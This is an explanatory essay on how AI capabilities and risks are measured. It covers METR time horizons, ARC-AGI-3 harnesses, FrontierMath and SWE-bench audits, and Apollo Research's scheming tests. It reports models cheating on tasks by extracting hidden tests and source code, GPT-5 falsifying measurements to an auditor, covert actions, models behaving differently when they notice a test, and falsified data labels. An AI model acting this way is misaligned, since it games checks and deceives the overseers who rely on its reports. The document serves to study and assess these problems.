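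The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 therefore overlap almost completely. METR can compare two models somewhat more precisely than these intervals imply, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But "at least 16 hours" mostly shows that Mythos Preview was too capable for the test to measure well.

The results for Opus 4.6 had already shown how much a time horizon depends on a few tasks. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did very well. One possible explanation was that the model had seen the tasks in training. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thought the results were probably legitimate, but it had to rely partly on Anthropic's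 word.

The shape of the curve can also cause a model's estimated horizon to fall when its results improve. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

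*How to game the METR plot* describes a similar oddity in METR's first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the tasks that take two to four hours. According to the post, only 14 tasks were in the range from one to four hours.

The March 2026 correction also addressed curves that were too shallow. METR's software had penalized steep slopes, which is a common way to keep fitted values moderate. The penalty had inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable kinds of curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to another 35%. Most of these changes stayed within the published intervals.

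METR publishes its analysis code and run results, so outsiders can check the curve fitting, but they can't repeat the whole experiment without the private tasks.

METR released a new version of the measurement, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. The release's title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, continues by describing these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, Astra's horizon is more than twice the length at which the old suite became unreliable, so the estimate must depend heavily on the new tasks.

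### Three objections and METR's replies

A common complaint is that a 50% success rate is too low a bar, since few people would hand work to an assistant that fails half the time. A model's time horizon depends heavily on this threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

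One of the main researchers behind the method, writing for METR (2026), agrees that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. But measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and almost none could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

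METR also argues that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. This reasonably supports using the horizon to track progress, but not using it to judge what a model can be trusted to do. The 80% figure is weaker support than it seems, because METR reads both figures off the same curve.

Lee objects that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves other people and goals that change along the way. METR largely accepts this. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew at broadly similar rates but differed greatly in length. Those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR has also found that models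 do worse on messier tasks, and score substantially lower when marking covers the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

The November release added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

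Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is still widening. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of task that models complete at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence counts against those extrapolations more than against METR's results on its own tasks. In this case, the developer's data makes AI look less impressive than the outside measurement does.

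The human times are also open to doubt. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's contractors had weak incentives to work fast. The absurd figure in the title comes from an alternative measure, based on the task length at which the model's performance and people's performance cross. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, that measure would fall to 35.9 minutes.

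METR also says its times are probably too long because the contractors lack the background that someone doing the job would have. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. Other methods would raise the times. One would be to count failed attempts, which METR ignores, since a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that.

The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

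METR's main reply is that such errors matter much less for the growth rate. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a large error in the times would barely change how fast horizons have doubled since 2019. This argument is weaker for recent models, because METR had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimates for the other 26 could make the speed-up in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

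### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon for it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

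METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that under the usual method, Sol was about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of both. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, counting cheating as success had changed the estimate by only about 40%.

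Which figure to use depends on what counts as an ability. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the ability is doing the task as set. But a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task honestly, and the run does not show whether it can, so the 11.3-hour figure could be too low.

Counting cheating as success makes sense if what matters is whether the model gets the result by any means. Finding hidden source code takes some skill, and a model with that skill might also be good at getting around safeguards. But METR's scale doesn't fit these successes, because it rates a task by how long a person takes to do it properly. If a person could find the hidden answer to a 20-hour task in ten minutes, a model that finds it has not shown that it can do a 20-hour task.

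Leaving the runs out would be neutral only if the remaining runs were representative. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals without settling which figure is right. METR had to decide what it was measuring before it could choose a correction. Physicists on Fermilab's muon experiment also had to correct their data, for example for the movement of the beam, but they agreed on the quantity they were trying to measure.

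Sol's results also mix capability with propensity. The horizon is meant to measure what a model can do, but Sol's depended on how often it cheated. METR thinks that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol might have had a quite different horizon with different instructions.

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

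### What METR needs from developers

METR could not have done most of this work before release without the developers' help. For Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through its programming interface, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk. METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, but it accepts free access and tokens (the units developers use to charge for a model) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

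How much time METR has to test a model also depends on the developer. A horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, because the test software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. By miclchen's count, METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with an early version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval for the text of the Sol report, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and again said that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR can freely publish any part of the evaluation that relies only on now-public information. It should therefore be free to publish a time-horizon estimate once the model is on sale, but not a judgement about risk that depends on what OpenAI told it in private.

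In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR describes these exercises partly as trials of how outside evaluation could work. It also reviews developers' own risk reports. By late September 2026, METR had listed 15 evaluation reports on particular models, 12 of which came from partnerships with the developer. The other three, which METR marks "No company involvement", covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download and run.

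## ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath: who owns a test and who sets its conditions

METR got three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring the same runs in three ways. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. ARC Prize reported both scores on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### One model, two harnesses

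ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must work out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level, the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes a level and on how its number of moves compares with that median.

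ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve the game, but it has to decide what to write down and carries only those notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a developer has built for its own models. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning between requests and include compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

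ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much it reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
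| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. But ARC Prize switched on both memory features together, so we can't tell from the table how much each one contributed.

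### OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness

OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's test conditions five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had done well at other games. Its researchers looked at Sol's attempts and found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

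OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and compaction instead of the cut-off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games, although people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize answered that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair, according to The Decoder. It kept the Standard harness but began reporting adapter results too with Astra, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both. The Astra runs support OpenAI's factual claim about the harness, and they are better evidence than OpenAI's own experiment because an outside body ran them on games it had not published.

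### Which score describes the model?

The case for the 62.7% score is that the model has to do more of the work itself. If each developer supplies its own memory software, a comparison of two models partly reflects how well each developer's engineers built that software. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

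The case for 99.9% is that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and customers use them that way. Using the same interface for every model can still handicap one that depends on a feature the interface lacks. People playing the games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems odd to compare them with a model that is denied its earlier reasoning.

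Both scores measure the model combined with software. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, because everyone faces the same restrictions. People using Astra will use the best software they have, so the adapter score is a better guide to what they can do with it, including how they could misuse it. The gap also suggests that Astra failed in the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had learned, since it could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game when it kept its reasoning.

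ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. Astra built map readers, planners and search tools for particular games. ARC Prize's human testers had no such help, which makes the comparison with people less fair, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the harness in that sentence. Many news reports then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admitted doing so in its own launch coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times as high.

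ARC Prize called Astra a step change in ability but declined to call it AGI. When it released the test, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize did concede that it had been wrong to expect models to need more moves than people even when they solved a game. In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

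### Why testers hide the questions

Both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's Semi-Private games. ARC Prize has published 25 other games for anyone to play. Scores on these public games can mislead, because developers can practise on them and a model's training data may include them. One entrant in an ARC Prize competition said that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard rank.

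Hidden games also let the tester check other people's claims. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize could test this company's claim about its own product by running the same harness on games that Strands has never seen.

But a tester can't completely hide questions from a developer whose servers run the model. ARC-AGI-3's games have to pass through those servers during the test, and the tester relies on the developer not to keep and use them. OpenAI had much more access to FrontierMath's questions because it owned most of them.

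### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program, which software marks. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems from Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns them and can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

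This gave OpenAI an advantage even if it never trained a model on the problems. It could run early versions of a model on the test as often as it liked and keep the changes that raised the score, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether OpenAI had done this.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was involved. It asked before it announced the test in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model the following month. Epoch then made the partnership public, but it explained who owned the problems and who could see the solutions only after contributors and researchers had raised concerns.

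Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them. They might reasonably have cared, because a problem written to test AI companies' models can also help a company improve its models.

### What the held-out problems show

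Epoch withholds some material from OpenAI so that it can compare a model's score on problems OpenAI has solutions to with its score on the rest. If the model did much better on the first group, OpenAI's access to the solutions would be a likely reason.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Not held out | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
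| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

OpenAI had the text of the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 but not their solutions, and it had neither for Tier 4. The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access helped. But the check is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a rough calculation suggests that the gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

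Holding out solutions can't stop a model from finding an unexpected shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

OpenAI also ran FrontierMath itself, without Epoch's involvement, and its scores for models such as o3 differed from Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the difference: a more powerful harness, more computing power, and a different selection of problems. Epoch also changed its own conditions in November 2025, when it allowed models to use ten times as much text per problem because they were increasingly running into the limit.

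After the criticism, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly from the outset. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions, and it promises on the collection's *FrontierMath* page to grant this access uniformly and to no one exclusively. Unsolved problems have no known solutions to leak, which removes much of the need for a held-out set.

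### The errors in FrontierMath

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

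Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised every model's score and left the ranking much the same. So the old version had ranked the models fairly well but understated how good they all were.

Errors can favour particular companies, though. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its software was wrongly marking answers to one Tier 4 problem. When it re-marked the old answers, the models that had answered correctly were GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2, all made by OpenAI.

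Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set. OpenAI rounded this to 98% when it announced that the model had saturated this test as well. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, so the score means Astra solved 40 of the 41 unpublished ones. OpenAI's access to solutions can explain very little of this result, because Epoch had held out 20 Tier 4 problems before the correction. Even if all seven problems that Epoch removed were among those 20, 13 were left, and Astra solved at least 12 of them. This assumes that Epoch has kept the remaining held-out problems from OpenAI.

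### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

Epoch found the errors in FrontierMath, its own test, but a developer, OpenAI, did much of the checking of the programming test SWE-bench. In SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, a model gets a description of a real fault in open-source software and has to repair the code. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. The industry adopted this set, called SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure.

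By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting scores. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

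Some tests required details that were not in the description. One accepted a repair only if it included a function named "get_annotation", although a programmer could fix the fault without one. Others required extra work, and in one case the tests checked whether three faults had been repaired when the model had been told about only one.

OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of specific problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A single score therefore could not separate the effect of bad tests, which made models look worse than they were, from the effect of memorization, which made them look better.

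OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. By the time OpenAI published an audit of this test too, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

For this second audit, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken. The true share could be higher, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter got no closer review.

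If all of these tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some models evidently passed broken tasks. One likely reason is that the tests for some tasks accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Another is that models copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models took solutions from the software's recorded history.

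Outside organisations that rely on a popular test can inherit such faults. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro as developers were switching to it, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### How far to trust a developer that finds faults

OpenAI has an interest in showing that a test underrates its models, and the way it chose problems for its first audit favoured this finding. It reviewed the problems a model tended to fail, where a faulty test is likely to have lowered the model's score, but did not give the same review to the ones the model passed. Fermilab's hidden clock was meant to prevent a similar bias.

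Other evidence makes it unlikely that OpenAI was just making excuses. It exposed memorised answers in its own model, had to retract its own advice, and had put together the first set it criticised. Its second audit counted tests that were too easy as well as too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that test "Flawed" too.

Developers are also well placed to find these faults, because they run the tests many times and can pay engineers to study the failures. Faults in coding tests affect more than a company's reputation, because OpenAI uses such tests in its safety decisions.

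A fairer audit would choose problems at random from both those that models pass and those they fail, and would define what counts as a fault before anyone knew how the corrections would change the scores. The tester could then decide which corrections to accept, as ARC Prize did when it added a second harness and kept the first.

SWE-bench's problems and tests are public, so outsiders can check many of OpenAI's complaints about it, but this is also how the answers got into training data. Epoch has kept nearly all of FrontierMath secret, which protects it from such leaks but also meant that very few people could have noticed that more than a third of the problems were faulty.

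## Apollo Research's tests for covert behaviour in models that notice tests

Apollo Research wants to know why a model acted as it did. This is harder than grading answers to FrontierMath problems, which are right or wrong whatever the model's reasons. Its main concern is scheming. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) defines a scheming AI as one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

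According to *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025), a model can scheme only if it pursues goals, understands its own situation, and can conclude that deception would serve those goals. This makes testing difficult, since a model that understands its situation well enough to scheme may also work out that someone is testing it.

Apollo counts covert actions because nobody can observe a secret goal directly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes a joint study with Apollo, defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

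### A test with falsified measurements

Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives more detail on the test in which GPT-5 sometimes reported false results under pressure. In the test, the model works for an organisation that regulators might shut down, and it has one tool to take measurements and another to report them to an auditor.

Apollo runs the test with a weak and a strong statement of the model's goal. It checks whether the model reports a false value and whether it sticks to the falsehood when the auditor asks about it.

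| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak goal: reported a false value | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Weak goal: kept to it in the audit | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Strong goal: reported a false value | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Strong goal: kept to it in the audit | 1% | 18% | 99% |

One scenario doesn't reliably show how honest a model is in general. OpenAI's older o3 looks more honest than GPT-5 in this scenario, but across 24 of Apollo's environments it acted covertly in 5.1% of runs, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.

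The averages also depend on what Apollo counts as deception. After OpenAI published its GPT-5 system card, Apollo adopted a stricter definition for one environment, an impossible coding task, and GPT-5's measured rate of covert action there fell from 57% to 2.1%.

Even a clear falsehood can have several explanations. In one run, GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature. It invented a backup refrigerator and made up a temperature for it. The model may have been protecting its operator, as instructed. It may also have convinced itself that the report was defensible, treated the scenario as a game in which nobody could get hurt, or had some aim of its own.

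The results fit the first explanation best. GPT-5 lied far more often when the operator stated the goal more emphatically, and in those runs it typically reasoned that the goal overrode its usual honesty. A model with a secret aim would have less reason to respond to the operator's wording. So the test mainly shows that GPT-5 will sometimes deceive an auditor on its operator's behalf. That is dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence of scheming in Apollo's sense.

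### Training models to stop

In their joint study, published in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI examined whether training could remove covert behaviour. Before the training, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of runs and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also acted covertly.

The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short list of principles before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report any violations and to refuse and escalate if it could not comply. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. To check that the training carried over to new situations, they used environments built by different people and methods from the training environments. Covert actions fell to 0.4% of runs for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini, although some rare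 but serious failures remained.

OpenAI led most of the model training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, but it also built training environments, and the two teams shared the training and test data. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the models' hidden reasoning throughout the project. Apollo was therefore testing a remedy it had helped make, so the roughly thirtyfold improvement is a joint research result rather than an outside check on OpenAI's work.

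OpenAI also acknowledged that the training might only have made its models better at hiding their deception, a concern METR later raised. In a separate OpenAI test using conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the same training had a smaller effect, reducing deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI could not fully explain the difference. It warned that the two tests used different methods, but suggested that models might behave better in Apollo's environments because they recognised those environments as tests.

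### How much does noticing a test matter?

The researchers tested this idea by editing o3's chain of thought. When they deleted the model's reasoning that it might be in an evaluation and let it continue, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives these figures.

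This is good evidence that awareness of being tested affected o3's behaviour, because the researchers changed only that awareness. But the effect looks too small to explain the whole improvement from training. If noticing a test roughly halves covert behaviour, a model that always noticed would go from 13% to about 7%, well above the 0.4% that the study found after training. The trained model did notice tests more often, though, and may also have reacted more strongly when it noticed them.

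OpenAI saw awareness of being tested rise during ordinary capability training as well as during anti-scheming training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a summary of a talk by Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), gives awareness rates of 20.6% for an experimental model and 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are different models, so the figures do not measure a rise within a single training run. Hobbhahn attributed the experimental model's awareness mainly to capability training, but thought Claude Sonnet 4.5's came mostly from the training meant to make it behave well.

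The effect of test awareness on behaviour is easy to misread without an experiment like the one on o3. The GPT-5 system card included a finding from Apollo that the model acted covertly less often in runs where it voiced suspicion of a test, which seemed to show that GPT-5 behaved better when it knew it was being watched. Apollo later repeated the analysis with better grading and withdrew that interpretation.

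The problem was that Apollo had pooled runs from different scenarios. Suppose a model notices 30% of tests in one scenario and lies in 1% of runs there, while in another it notices 5% and lies in 10%. Suppose also that noticing doesn't affect how often it lies in either scenario. With 1,000 runs of each, the model lies in 2.3% of the runs where it notices and 6.2% of the others, because it notices more often in the scenario where it lies less.

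Apollo found no significant link between awareness of being tested and covert action within most of its scenarios. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly when it voiced awareness, apparently because it reasoned more about the ethical conflict in those runs. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than in ordinary use. The model reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of runs and recognised a test of its honesty or ethics in 14%.

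Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. The study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they voiced awareness of being tested far more often there.

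The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the warnings were malicious instructions it should resist, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen cautioned that they had matched the tests to real cases only approximately. But if they are right, an evaluator cannot assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

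These results suggest that a model may behave well because it does whatever it thinks the grader rewards, rather than because it is honest or scheming. A July 2026 paper listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page found that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models increases this tendency.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026 and released the model on 5 February. The model's *System Card* (2026) includes a summary of Apollo's testing, which Apollo co-wrote with Anthropic. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often voiced awareness that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked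 that nobody treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, claims that Apollo could not produce meaningful results because Opus 4.6 was too aware of being tested, and that Anthropic buried this in its system card. The first claim is slightly overstated. The model's awareness made Apollo's existing tests uninformative, but Apollo thought new experiments might help, and it had less than two weeks before the release. The second claim has some merit. Anthropic gave Apollo's work its own heading and called the results inconclusive, but this appears on page 119 of a document of more than 200 pages. The abstract, which describes Opus 4.6 as well-aligned, does not mention Apollo.

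In the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute reported much less evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 than Apollo did. The model mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of the institute's test conversations, compared with about 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The two evaluators used different scenarios, which may explain why their results differ.

But the institute also asked the models directly which of two conversations was a test. Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was therefore better at recognising tests but less likely to mention that it had, so an evaluator who counted only voiced suspicions would have concluded that awareness had fallen. Anthropic likewise described the model as "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

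### Apollo's findings on later models

Apollo continued to assess new models in 2026. Most of these findings come from its own list, and the one on GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Report published | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | Near-perfect scores on tests of ability to sabotage AI research, above human baselines |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | No formal assessment |
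| GPT-5.4 | March | Low rates of covert deception, deliberate underperformance and sabotage, similar to earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than earlier models |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May | Highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than the models it was compared with |
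| GPT-6 Astra | September | Low rates of misbehaviour, but no substantial evidence about alignment |

In late 2025, Apollo could still say that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. Its headline findings on GPT-5.5 and Sol only compare each model with others. This is weaker reassurance, because it depends on the earlier models having been safe, and because an increase in awareness of being tested from one model to the next could hide a change in behaviour.

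Meta published the finding about its own model in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which otherwise describes low rates of deception.

Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo tested it in six environments, including a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of this task. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When Apollo's instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its earlier false claims or failed to correct them.

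The difference from the 20,000 runs is too large to be chance, since the original rate would have produced about 34 false labels. Astra may have stopped because the explanation made the harm clear, or because it made the purpose of the test more obvious.

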